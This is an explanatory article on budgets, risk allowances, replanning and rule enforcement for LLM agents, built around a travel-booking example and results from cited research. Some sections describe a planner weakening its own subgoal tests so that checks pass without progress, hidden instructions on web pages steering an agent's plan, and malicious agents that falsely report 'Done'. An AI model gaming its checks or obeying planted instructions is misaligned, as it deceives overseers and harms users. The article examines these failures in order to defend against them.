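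| 9 | Buy the registration | 3 | 2 | $160 |
| 10 | Read the registration's confirmation | 2 | 2 | $160 |

The agent finishes with two calls left, exactly enough to cancel the hotel and the flight. The budget program would block an eleventh call for another search, because that would leave only one call for two cancellations. It would allow an eleventh call that cancels one of the bookings.

The new order also changes the contracts. When the flight came first, the hotel contract could require an arrival date from the airline's confirmation. With the hotel first, the agent has to take the date from the flight's listing. The checker compares the ticket with the hotel booking after call 8. If the dates differ, the agent can't rebook the hotel without using calls it needs for the registration and the reserve, so it would have to give up the trip and pay the $60 fee.

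### INTENT: lookahead with a budget

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents INTENT, a working system that combines replanning with a budget for agents that pay for each tool call. Whenever the agent proposes a call, INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan before the agent spends anything. A small language model generates a plausible successful reply to each call, and the agent continues as if the reply were real. This produces the list of calls the agent would make if every call succeeded.

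A second small model estimates ρ, the probability that a call will give the agent what it wants. If a call costs c, and the agent repeats it until it succeeds, the expected number of attempts is 1/ρ and the expected cost is c/ρ. INTENT accepts the proposed call if the agent can pay for it now and

γ × (the sum of c/ρ over all the calls in the simulated plan) ≤ the remaining budget.

The factor γ sets how cautious the system is. In the main tests γ was 0.5, so INTENT would accept a plan estimated to cost up to twice the remaining budget. When INTENT rejects a call, it shows the agent the simulated list of calls with their prices and success probabilities, and the agent replans.

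In one example from the paper, an agent has 50 credits to collect financial data about Google. It proposes to get the cash flow statement from a tool that costs 38 credits and has an estimated success probability of 0.35, which makes the expected cost about 109 credits. The income statement adds about 11. Half of the total is about 60, which is over the budget, so INTENT rejects the call. The agent then proposes a tool that costs 7 credits, but INTENT rejects it too because its success probability of 0.02 makes the expected cost 350. The third proposal costs 9 credits and passes, and the agent collects all three statements for 43 credits. An agent that only had the prices and its balance in the prompt bought the 38-credit statement, noted that it had 12 credits left, and then made a call that cost 23.

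Liu, Tian and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks from an existing benchmark of tool use. Each task had a budget of 50 and 20 available tools:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
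| Blocking calls that the agent can't pay for | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within the budget. BATS, the budget-aware research system, solved 53.0% and 52.8% of tasks after the researchers adapted it to a single budget, and used more than twice as many tokens as INTENT.

Blocking alone kept every run within budget. The forecast helps the agent finish by steering it away from calls that would leave too little budget for the rest of the task. Simulating the whole plan accounts for only a small part of this benefit. With GPT-4.1 mini, a version that applied the cost estimate only to the next call still solved 60.2% of tasks. Much of INTENT's advantage over blocking therefore seems to come from estimating the cost of retries and telling the agent about it, although the blocking method also searched for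 solutions differently.

The benchmark had no prices, so the researchers assigned each tool a random price between 5 and 50, which made cheap tools as likely to be good as expensive ones. In a real market, better data often costs more, so an agent that switched to a cheaper tool might lose more quality than it did here. The model that estimates success was also trained on about 86,000 recorded calls related to the same benchmark.

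INTENT's forecast is an average, whereas the admission rule uses the worst case. An agent can also override a rejection by immediately proposing the same call again, which INTENT accepts if the agent can pay for it. This does little harm in the benchmark, where an agent can stop at any time for free by giving an answer. The booking agent has to pay to stop, so it would need the admission rule as well.

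INTENT also lacks the check on results in step 6. In the Google example, the agent had to report the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. It didn't have the figure for current liabilities, so it subtracted shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which gives a different quantity. The paper presents this run as a success. A contract for the answer could have required a source for each number, and a checker would then have rejected the ratio.

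### Replanning can reset a risk allowance

Some budgets limit the probability of failure rather than the amount of a resource used. A designer might accept a 1% chance that a run ends in a serious failure, and so require every plan to have at most a 1% chance of failure. If the agent replans 20 times, each new plan is allowed another 1%. The agent executes only the first action of each plan, but that action may carry the plan's entire risk, for instance if the planner takes a risky shortcut first and plans to be careful afterwards. If all 20 plans did this, each would satisfy the limit, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

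The solution is to debit risk in the same way as money. The sum that bounded the failure of ten subgoals, known as Boole's inequality, can also bound the risk of a whole run. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives the resulting rule. If ξ is the acceptable risk for the whole plan and γᵢ is the share of constraint i, the shares must satisfy

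γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ ≤ ξ.

Across replans, the budget program would subtract the risk of each executed action from what remains of ξ. It must do this even when nothing goes wrong, because returning the allowance after each lucky step led to the 18%.

The constraints need not get equal shares of the allowed risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, plan the flight of a small passenger aircraft past a storm and a no-fly zone, with a limit on the probability of entering either. Earlier methods gave every constraint the same share, which made the aircraft keep a wide margin everywhere. Ono and colleagues let the planner choose the shares, so it can use more of the allowed risk where flying close to an obstacle shortens the route, and almost none over open country.

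Adding up risks can still be too strict. A 1% limit split equally over 20 steps allows each step a risk of only 0.05%, and over 1,000 steps only 0.001%. If failures tend to occur together, the true overall risk is well below the sum, and the agent is more cautious than it needs to be.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid the sum by comparing each new plan with the old one. At every step, the agent calculates the probability of finishing the mission safely from its present state if it keeps its current plan. A new plan must be at least as safe from that state. Suppose a mission starts with a 99% chance of staying within its limits. If the riskiest part goes well and the old plan's chance rises to 99.8%, the new plan must also reach 99.8%, because aiming for 99% again would give up the gain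 in safety. If the mission goes badly and the old plan's chance falls to 95%, the new plan has to reach only 95%, since 99% may no longer be possible.

At least one plan always satisfies the rule, because the agent can keep the old one. Replacing the rest of a plan with something at least as safe, in every state that the agent might have reached, can't make the whole mission less safe. By induction, the mission stays at least as safe as its first plan, however often the agent replans. Wang and Gros also allow each new plan k to be less safe than the old one, as long as it keeps at least a fraction γₖ of the old plan's safety probability. The final probability is then at least the initial one multiplied by all the γₖ. An agent that starts with a 99.5% safe plan and has to achieve 99% can use the difference to switch to plans that need fewer resources.

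The proof covers plans that extend to the end of the mission, and it assumes the probabilities are correct. Engineers can calculate these for some vehicles, but nobody has comparable figures for most of what an LLM agent does. Counting risky actions is cruder but easier to enforce. For example, a designer could allow at most three payments to unfamiliar sellers per run, regardless of how often the agent replans.

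### Replanning uses the budget it protects

Each new plan takes time and tokens, and an LLM agent's later plans take more of both because the planner rereads a growing record. Suppose the record has 2,000 tokens at the first step and grows by 1,000 with each step. Over 12 steps, an agent that replans at every step reads 90,000 tokens, while one that replans at every third step, starting with the first, reads 26,000.

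*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in simulated robots and vehicles whose planner is a language model. Each request for a new plan had a deadline. Without limits on replanning, the agents completed all their tasks in three simulators, but between 85.5% and 100% of the new plans arrived late, which the success rate alone would not have shown. In a test with eight vehicles at a road junction, the slowest 5% of requests took more than 8.5 seconds against a deadline of 2.5 seconds, so a real car would have been driving on an outdated plan.

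The BRACE controller decides whether to replan and what resources to allow for it. After each replanning call, it waits a minimum number of steps before making another. It also keeps a new plan for a minimum number of steps, but can relax both rules if failures continue. Each call has a deadline and a cap on the tokens the planner may read. To meet the cap, a companion program, E-RECAP, removes the parts of the record it predicts will be least useful. It always keeps the most recent part and the beginning, which contains the task description.

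With both programs, the share of late plans fell to 4.7% in two of the simulators and 50% in the third, and the agents still completed every task. In a harder version of one task, agents with a fixed plan or unlimited replanning never succeeded, but 80% succeeded with BRACE and E-RECAP. In a small test with a real robot arm, the arm succeeded in picking up fruit in 8% of attempts with a single plan, 24% with unlimited replanning and 40% with BRACE and E-RECAP.

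Most of the gain in speed seems to come from shortening the planner's input. In one simulator, E-RECAP alone reduced late plans about as much as E-RECAP and BRACE together, and keeping only the most recent text, up to the same length cap, eliminated late plans. The evidence for the rules about when to replan is weaker, and two of the three simulator comparisons used only ten runs each.

Shortening the record is also dangerous because it may remove a limit. In that simulator, the planner's input shrank from about 235 tokens to 20, too few to hold a budget, a contract and a list of rules. The programs that enforce the limits therefore need their own copy outside the planner's input.

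In the combined loop, the budget program should count the planner's tokens and time in step 3. The agent also needs a fallback it can carry out without further planning. Otherwise it could use its last tokens searching for a better plan and have none left to work out how to stop. A minimum interval between plans is acceptable for the booking agent because the checks still run before every action. If a check fails during the interval, the agent can wait or fall back.

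### A planner can rewrite its own tests

When a result fails its check, the planner makes a new plan, which can have new subgoals. Suppose the checker finds no confirmed hotel room for the arrival date. The planner could look for another room, or it could replace the subgoal "room confirmed" with "booking request sent", which is already true. The new plan would then pass without any progress on the trip. This can happen without the planner intending it. If the planner searches for any plan that passes the tests and can also change the tests, making a test easier is often the simplest way to pass.

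The agent needs to be able to change some contracts, for example if it books the hotel before the flight. A workable rule is to fix the final conditions and the limits before the run and let the planner change only the intermediate steps. The checker must then confirm that the new steps still lead to the fixed conditions. A contract that replaces a single earlier one should require no more beforehand and guarantee at least as much afterwards. For example, "room confirmed, with breakfast" can replace "room confirmed", but "request sent" can't. If the planner can't meet the final conditions, the user has to decide whether to relax them.

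*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for systems in which a central planner directs several LLM agents. If such a system uses the agents' reports to write new security rules whenever it replans, a malicious report can change the rules that should contain it. The Kaer system therefore keeps its rules fixed. The user chooses which capabilities a task may use, and the planner needs the user's permission to add one. A repair to the plan can't change completed steps.

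These policies govern what the agents may do and who may receive their output, but they don't set the standard the work must meet. When an agent reports that no result can satisfy its instructions, one repair Kaer suggests to the planner is to relax the constraint. This may be sensible when a search's criteria are too narrow, but it would also let the planner waive the travel budget, so such a limit belongs with the fixed policies.

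### Outsiders can steer the new plan

More frequent replanning gives malicious text more opportunities to influence an agent. An LLM agent replans when it gets new information, and much of that information is text that other people wrote. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the traveller's card details to a certain address before booking. If the planner reads the page to decide what to do next, it may add that step to the plan.

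CaMeL, a design from 2025, removes the opportunity by fixing the plan before reading any untrusted text. *SPA* (2026), which develops a related defence, describes CaMeL as using two language models. One reads only the user's request and turns it into a program. The other reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text, but can't change the program. Its answers become values in the program, such as a price or a date, and the first model never reads them. Before each tool call, the system also checks rules about what that tool may do with data from each source. A false price on a hotel page could still affect which of the program's branches runs, but it couldn't add a payment to the program.

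A fixed program gives up most of what replanning offers. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan before they act, calls a static plan inherently brittle, because tools fail and data arrives in unexpected formats. It recommends adding a replanner, a model call made after each step to keep the plan, replace it or end the task. The replanner needs information about the results to judge progress, which brings back the risk unless something filters them. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that designs like CaMeL have so far worked only with small sets of well-defined tools, whose effects the planner knows in advance, while a web browser is much less predictable.

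Kaer compromises by letting an agent that can't finish its step report only a reason from a short, fixed list, such as "information not found" or "access denied". The planner receives no other text from the agent. It can then repair the plan with seven kinds of change, such as running a step again, giving it to another agent or inserting a new step. The system accepts the repaired plan only if it satisfies the policies, and gives up after a fixed number of failures.

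Mallick and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks that agents can't complete without replanning. In the attacks, one agent was malicious and tried to achieve one of 14 aims, such as deleting a database or ending the task early. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks completed without an attacker, and the second is the share of attacks that failed:

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
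|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, which replans from the agents' full replies | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve, which fixes its rules before the task starts | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

The system that replanned most freely completed the most tasks with every model and stopped the fewest attacks. Kaer stopped the most attacks but completed far fewer tasks than Magentic-One. The researchers designed the benchmark themselves. Each completion rate comes from only 70 runs, so the smaller differences between Kaer and ControlValve are uncertain.

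The restricted vocabulary explains many of Kaer's failures. If an agent discovers that the missing figures are on a certain web page, it can report that an input is missing but not where to find it. With both GPT-5.6 models, Kaer solved the same eight tasks and rarely completed the other six, most of which required information of this kind.

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer didn't involve replanning. The malicious agent either reported success and hid an instruction in its output, which the next agent followed, or did no work and returned "Done". Kaer doesn't check results, so it accepted both. When Mallick and colleagues had an LLM check each output, the share of these attacks that failed rose from about 87% to 96.8% with the two GPT-5.6 models. Step 6 of the combined loop performs this check. Restricting how the agent replans and checking its results protect against different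 attacks, so a designer can't substitute one for the other.

Checking a result usually requires reading it, however, and reading can restrict the agent's later actions. *Conflux* (2026) describes a system in which reading another party's data can only reduce what the agent may do afterwards. If the agent reads an untrusted document before a sensitive action, the system may block that action. The agent can avoid this by acting first, or by reading the document in an isolated part of the run. The booking agent can't always act first, because it should read the current price before it pays. A separate program could read the page instead and pass on only the price, the date and whether the check succeeded. This would keep hidden instructions from the planner, but it would also keep out useful information, such as a notice that the hotel's entrance is closed for repairs.

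## How much worse are the resulting plans?

Limits rule out some of the plans an agent could otherwise choose, and the best remaining plan may use more resources or achieve less. Researchers can quantify part of this loss with control theory and operations research, but they have to measure the rest in experiments. The measured loss depends heavily on whether a task counts as a success when the agent broke a rule to complete it.

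### What a short horizon costs

Suppose an agent pays $1 for each day a data subscription stays active, and can cancel it at any time for a $5 fee. If the agent plans four days ahead, keeping the subscription costs $4 and cancelling costs $5, so it keeps the subscription. It reaches the same conclusion every day when it replans, so it goes on paying forever, even though the best plan costs only $5 in total. If it plans six days ahead, keeping the subscription costs $6, so it cancels on the first day.

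A condition on each step rules out this kind of procrastination. Let Jₙ(s) be the cost of the best n-step plan from state s, and suppose that whenever the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′,

Jₙ(s) − Jₙ(s′) ≥ α × cost(s, a)

for some α above 0 and at most 1. Every dollar the agent spends then makes its next plan at least α dollars cheaper. Adding this up over the whole run shows that α times the total cost can't exceed Jₙ(s₀), the cost of the first plan. Since no action has a negative cost and the first plan covers only n steps, Jₙ(s₀) is at most J\*(s₀), the lowest possible cost of the whole task. Therefore

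total cost ≤ J\*(s₀) / α.

*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) uses this bound to judge how short a horizon can be. With α = 0.8, the agent spends at most 25% more than necessary. In the subscription example with a four-day horizon, the agent spends $1 and its next plan still costs $4, so α is zero and there is no bound.

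The value of α depends on the horizon and on how expensive the whole task is compared with a single step. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, assume that the best i-step plan from any state costs at most gᵢ times as much as the cheapest single action there. For an agent that replans after every step, they show that the condition holds with

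α = 1 − (gₙ − 1)P / (Q − P),

where P = (g₂ − 1)(g₃ − 1)…(gₙ − 1) and Q = g₂g₃…gₙ, as long as the result is positive. In the subscription example, the cheapest action costs $1 and the best i-day plan costs $i, up to a maximum of $5. The formula then gives these guarantees:

| Horizon | α | Guaranteed maximum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0 | None | Unlimited |
| 6 days | 0.24 | $21.00 | $5 |
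| 8 days | 0.54 | $9.20 | $5 |
| 10 days | 0.72 | $6.95 | $5 |
| 15 days | 0.91 | $5.48 | $5 |

The guarantee is loose because it has to cover every system with the same cost ratios, including much more difficult ones. It tightens towards the optimum as the horizon grows, if the ratios stay below a fixed number M. The horizon needed for any guarantee at all grows roughly in proportion to M ln M. With M = 10, an agent that replans after every step needs a horizon of 23 steps. An agent that carries out half of each plan before replanning needs only 14, because it has less opportunity to keep postponing the useful part. But Pannek and Worthmann warn that acting for longer without feedback can make the agent much less robust. They therefore add a test that lets it replan sooner whenever doing so preserves the guarantee.

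These bounds limit cost but don't by themselves keep the agent safe. Pannek and Worthmann assume that every permitted state has an action leading to another permitted state, which isn't true of a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away. A terminal safe set is one way to satisfy this assumption, but it can be difficult to design.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) requires the condition on α to hold only near the target. Its planner multiplies the cost of the last few steps of each plan by a weight λ of at least 1/α. This penalizes ending far from the target, so plans from a certain region of starting states end near it without an explicit requirement. From anywhere in that region, an acceptable plan continues to exist, the system settles at the target, and the total cost is at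 most λ times the lowest possible.

A larger weight extends the region but loosens the bound. In the paper's example, a system with two state variables, α is 0.7608, so the smallest permitted weight is 1.3144 and the cost is at most about 31% above the optimum. The largest region in the example uses a weight of 10,000, which limits the cost only to 10,000 times the optimum, a bound too loose to be useful. For a particular starting state, a designer can get a tighter bound, because the weighted cost of the first plan is also an upper limit on the cost of the run. These bounds assume an exact world model, and with an inexact one a longer horizon may even do harm.

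### How the best route to a subgoal can be the wrong one

Subgoals can make a plan worse even when the planning horizon covers the whole task. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Thomas Dietterich shows this with a robot that has to get from the left room to a goal in the right room in as few moves as possible. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves the left room, and the second ends when it reaches the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one.

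Suppose the robot starts three moves from the upper door and two from the lower one. The lower door is the quickest way to complete the first subtask, but the whole journey then takes eight moves, compared with five through the upper door.

Dietterich calls the eight-move solution recursively optimal, which means each subtask uses the best method for its own goal, given the methods of any smaller subtasks it contains. The five-move solution is hierarchically optimal, which means no other solution with the same division into subtasks gets a better total result. Even a hierarchically optimal solution may be worse than one without subgoals, because the division may exclude the best route.

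The contracts for the booking agent have the same weakness. Suppose a later version of flight A costs $500 instead of $520 but lands after the last train, so the traveller needs a $45 taxi. Both flights satisfy the flight contract. A sub-plan that selects the cheapest acceptable ticket will use the later flight, and the traveller will pay $25 more in total. The checker won't detect this because it tests only whether the result is acceptable, not how well it prepares the agent for later steps.

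The remedy is to give each possible end state of a subtask a penalty that reflects the resources needed to continue from there. If the robot's first subtask adds a penalty of 2 for the upper door and 6 for the lower one, the five-move route becomes its best solution. The flight sub-plan could likewise add $45 for a late arrival. The checker's contract can stay as it is, since only the planner uses these penalties.

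However, the right values depend on the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method that guesses them, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats, but this can take as long as solving the whole problem without subtasks. He accepts recursive optimality because it lets a designer solve a subtask once and reuse it in many tasks. A compromise is to give a subtask only the facts about the wider task that affect its best solution. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), Dietterich's method lets a designer do this by passing those facts to the subtask as parameters. For instance, the robot's exit subtask could receive the goal's location.

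Badly defined subgoals can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. If the second subtask also ended when the robot left the right-hand room, the shortest way to complete it would often be to walk back through a door. The robot would then go back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time it left one. Every check would pass, so only a budget would stop it.

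### The price of a budget

Economists and operations researchers measure the cost of a limit by its shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser. The booking agent has four ways to complete the trip, and its exposure cap determines which of them it may use:

| Exposure cap | Cheapest complete booking | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Below $160 | None | – |
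| $160 to $409 | Flight A, flexible hotel | $950 |
| $410 to $479 | Flight A, fixed-rate hotel | $870 |
| $480 to $729 | Flight B, flexible hotel | $810 |
| $730 or more | Flight B, fixed-rate hotel | $730 |

Without an exposure cap the agent would pay $730, so the $300 cap costs the traveller $220. The shadow price at $300 is still zero, because a cap of $301 wouldn't permit any new booking. Saving the first $80 requires $110 of extra exposure, or about 73 cents saved per extra dollar at risk. Shadow prices work best when quantities can vary smoothly, as in a refinery. When the agent must choose between whole bookings, a table like this one is more useful. The $1,000 price ceiling also has a shadow price of zero, since the cheapest booking under the exposure cap costs $950.

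The $220 is like an insurance premium. A traveller who has to cancel after everything is booked loses $160 with the capped agent and $730 with the uncapped one. The cap saves $570 if the trip falls through and costs $220 if it doesn't, so on average it saves money when the chance of cancellation is above 28%. A traveller who is almost sure to go might still pay $220 for the cap because a loss of $730 would be hard to bear.

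A designer could replace the cap with a charge for exposure and let the agent minimise the price plus the charge. At more than about 44 cents per dollar of exposure, the agent would choose the same $950 booking as it does under the $300 cap. But no rate would make it choose flight A with the fixed-rate hotel, the best booking under a $410 cap, because another booking always has a lower total. A charge also doesn't enforce a hard budget, because the agent could still accept more exposure in return for a large enough discount.

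### Whether replanning recovers the loss

A budget has to last for a whole run, so the agent must decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. Airlines face this problem when they sell seats, and research on their methods shows that replanning can help much less than expected, even though a fixed spending plan can't respond to surprises.

*A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management* (Bumpensanti and Wang, 2018) studies an airline that must make a final decision to accept or reject each ticket request as it arrives. The airline can approximate the best policy by replacing random demand with its average and solving a linear program, which gives the number of requests of each type to accept. If it follows the first solution throughout, its expected revenue loss compared with the best policy grows with the square root of its size, so an airline with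 100 times as many seats and requests loses about ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much per seat.

The airline could instead re-solve the program after every unit of time, using the seats that remain. Bumpensanti and Wang prove that the loss can still grow with the square root of size, as it does without re-solving. They also cite earlier examples in which re-solving made the results worse.

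Suppose, for example, that an airline has 100 seats and expects 100 requests at $300 and another 100 at $100. Its first plan is to accept all the expensive requests and none of the cheap ones. Halfway through, only 45 of the expected 50 expensive requests have arrived, so 55 seats remain for an expected 50 more. The airline re-solves, and the new plan accepts each cheap request with a probability of 10% to fill the five spare seats. But the shortfall may be chance, and if 55 expensive requests arrive in the second half, every cheap ticket sold takes a seat from a customer who would have paid $200 more. An airline that re-solves constantly keeps making small, irreversible commitments in response to fluctuations that may soon disappear.

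Bumpensanti and Wang's method re-solves the program at only a few moments, mostly near the end, because earlier updates barely change the solution. It also applies thresholds to the acceptance probabilities and rejects a request when its probability is very low. Together, these steps keep the expected loss below a constant, regardless of the airline's size or its ratio of seats to demand. The number of times the method solves the program grows in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the airline's size.

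Frequent re-solving isn't harmful in itself. Bumpensanti and Wang describe a method by Vera and Banerjee that re-solves at every request and accepts the request only if its probability is above 0.5. The method's loss is also bounded by a constant.

Even without a threshold, re-solving after every unit of time is enough if small changes in demand wouldn't change which kinds of request the first solution accepts. With 120 seats in the example above, the airline would accept all the expensive requests and about 20 of the cheap ones. A few extra or missing requests would change the figure of 20, but the airline should still accept both kinds. Jasin and Kumar proved that the loss in such cases is bounded by a constant, although later work showed that this constant can be arbitrarily large if the solution is close to the point where the kinds accepted would change.

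Re-solving every period also works well if the decisions are continuous. *Constant Regret Re-solving Heuristics for Price-based Revenue Management* (Wang and Wang, 2021) studies a retailer that adjusts its price each period. When sales differ slightly from the forecast, the retailer changes the price slightly and doesn't have to round a fraction to a yes or no. Its loss stays below a constant unless its initial stock exactly matches what it would sell at the price that maximises revenue. In that case, simulations suggest the loss grows.

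LLM agents mostly choose between whole actions, so their situation is closer to the airline's. An agent with a fixed number of searches for a long series of questions should not start searching more freely because the first few questions happened to be easy. It can revise its search plan occasionally, and only when the change has a clear advantage. The checks on each action must still run every time, just as the airline never sells a seat it doesn't have. These proofs assume known average demand and concern large numbers of small decisions, so they provide little evidence about a single trip with 12 tool calls.

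### What is lost when a safety system takes over

A safety filter that replaces a dangerous action may choose one that is safe but useless. Model predictive shielding, for example, lets a learned policy act only while a simple backup policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts, usually by braking. A robot that needs to drive around an obstacle may therefore stop in front of it repeatedly.

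Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss recovery regret. For each state in which the backup policy takes over, they take the value of acting perfectly from that state and subtract the value of taking the backup action and acting perfectly afterwards. They then average this difference over the states the agent visits, counting it as zero wherever the learned policy keeps control.

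The dynamic version keeps the same safety test but searches for a better replacement action. A planner looks several steps ahead, considers only states from which the backup policy could still reach safety, and chooses the path with the best combination of rewards along the way and estimated reward afterwards. If it finds no path, the backup policy acts as before. With enough search, the upper bound on recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead and γ is the agent's discount factor per step. If γ is 0.9, looking ten steps further reduces the bound by about 65%.

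Banerjee and colleagues tested the method with a horizon of five steps on 13 simulated control problems, eight of which had moving obstacles. These are the results for a robot that can accelerate in any direction:

| Problem | Interventions per run, standard → dynamic | Total reward, standard → dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 → 9.3 | −1.3 → 13.2 |
| One rotating gate | 0.2 → 0.1 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
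| Two rotating gates | 28.3 → 4.5 | 11.5 → 12.7 |
| Two thicker gates | 239.8 → 24.2 | −0.9 → 13.0 |

At the thicker gates, the standard shield kept pushing the robot back outside, while the planner found a way through. A robot with two driven wheels gained less on the moving obstacles, where interventions fell only from 144.9 to 105.2 and the difference in reward was small compared with the variation between runs. Averaging the results for all eight problems gives 90 interventions with the standard shield and 21 with the dynamic one. The paper's text gives 124.1 and 24.7, which don't match, but the reduction is large either way.

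The learned policy also trained on the planner's recoveries, so it proposed fewer dangerous actions over time. The improvement therefore comes from both better training and better replacement actions, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two. Three other methods penalized violations in their training objective instead of blocking dangerous actions. On every problem with moving obstacles, these methods earned less reward than strict enforcement did. Their rewards ended up negative because they had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

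The method requires a perfect, deterministic world model. Planning took about 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. The same idea could help the booking agent. If the flexible hotel becomes too expensive, the simplest fallback is to cancel flight A and lose $60. But a planner could first look for another refundable hotel within the limits, as long as the agent reserved enough calls to cancel everything if the search failed.

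### Whether safety has to reduce success

Claims about how much safety mechanisms worsen plans are hard to compare because researchers count success differently. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which describes a safety system for web agents, separately measures the share of tasks completed, the share of runs that follow the policy, and the share that do both. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of LLM agents on aircraft emergencies, counts a run as a success only if it does both. It also reports the share of runs that were safe but incomplete.

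Suppose an unguarded agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 60. A guardrail then blocks all violations, and the agent finds a permitted way to complete five of the 20. Raw completion falls from 60 to 45, while completion within the rules rises from 40 to 45, so whether the guardrail appears to help depends on which figure is reported. Soteria had the same effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in Toolathlon, reducing the number of tasks it completed but increasing the number it completed without a violation.

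Three web agents in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The second figure fell from 18.2% with one policy in force to 7.1% with five or more. Newer agents also do worse on tasks with prohibitions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), models fully completed an average of 82.1% of business tasks without explicit prohibitions and 66.8% of those with them. They respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of the second group, so about a quarter of those tasks ended safely but with some of the work missing or wrong. The two groups contain different tasks, and according to the paper, the figures don't establish a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

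A better test compares the same agent on the same tasks with and without enforcement. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used an LLM to turn written policies into rules, automatically repaired or rejected faulty rules, and had a program check every tool call against those that remained. In airline tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also became more reliable, as the share of tasks it completed on every attempt rose significantly for two, three and four attempts. The benchmark measured completion independently of the new rules, so this gain didn't come from redefining success.

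Enforcement can help in this setting because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) points out that a forbidden change often makes the database wrong, so an agent that breaks the policy also tends to fail the task. In that paper's airline runs without a gate, only 10 of 189 successes contained a violation. The proportion depends on the agent, and it was higher in unguarded runs by the model Yu and colleagues used, where 17 of 98 successes contained a violation.

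On banking tasks, however, task completion without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. When attackers planted instructions in the data, their success rate fell from 46.5% to zero and the agent completed slightly more of its own tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to payments like "pay the bill", where the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. Their rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it blocks these legitimate payments as well as payments to an attacker's account. CaMeL, which also restricts what untrusted data can do, completed 77% of tasks in its best-known test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

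Some of the loss comes from bad rules. Yu and colleagues used an LLM to translate a requirement to authenticate users before any action, but the resulting rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. A designer can often find such errors before deployment by checking the rules against recorded runs in which an agent succeeded without them. In one test, a rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs.

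Other tasks really do conflict with the rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that includes the banking tasks. In 26 of those 71 runs, the user had requested the forbidden action. Better planning can't complete those tasks within the rules, so someone has to change the rule, approve an exception or leave the task undone.

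## How much independence does the agent lose?

When a rule forbids what the user wants, or the agent can't tell what the user wants, the agent can hand the decision to a person. Engineers call this an escalation. Each escalation reduces the agent's independence somewhat, and it adds safety only if the person makes a better decision than the agent would have.

### Measuring independence

An action is consequential if it spends money, changes data or commits somebody to something. In its ten-call run, the booking agent takes three consequential actions: it books the hotel, books the flight and buys the registration. Suppose the traveller wants to approve the last two and takes 20 minutes to answer each request:

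| Measure | Booking agent |
|---|---|
| Share of consequential actions taken without a person | 1 of 3 |
| Escalations per task | 2 |
| Time spent waiting | 40 minutes |
| Permitted run length | 6 calls before the first request |

A designer needs several measures of independence because one can change while another stays the same. If the agent asked about both purchases at once, it would escalate once and wait 20 minutes, but it would still take only one of the three actions on its own. Blocked actions also reduce independence, as when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared budget stopped most purchases during a price alert.

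### A price for each action

A simple count treats a small refund and a deleted database alike. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, instead measures how much authority an agent gets for a given amount of money at risk. An outside program sorts every tool call into one of seven classes, using fixed facts such as whether the call moves money. Each class has a safe default, which the program carries out if it refuses the original action:

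| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | The action itself |
| Addition | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | The action itself |
| Reversible change | Update a database row | Record what would change |
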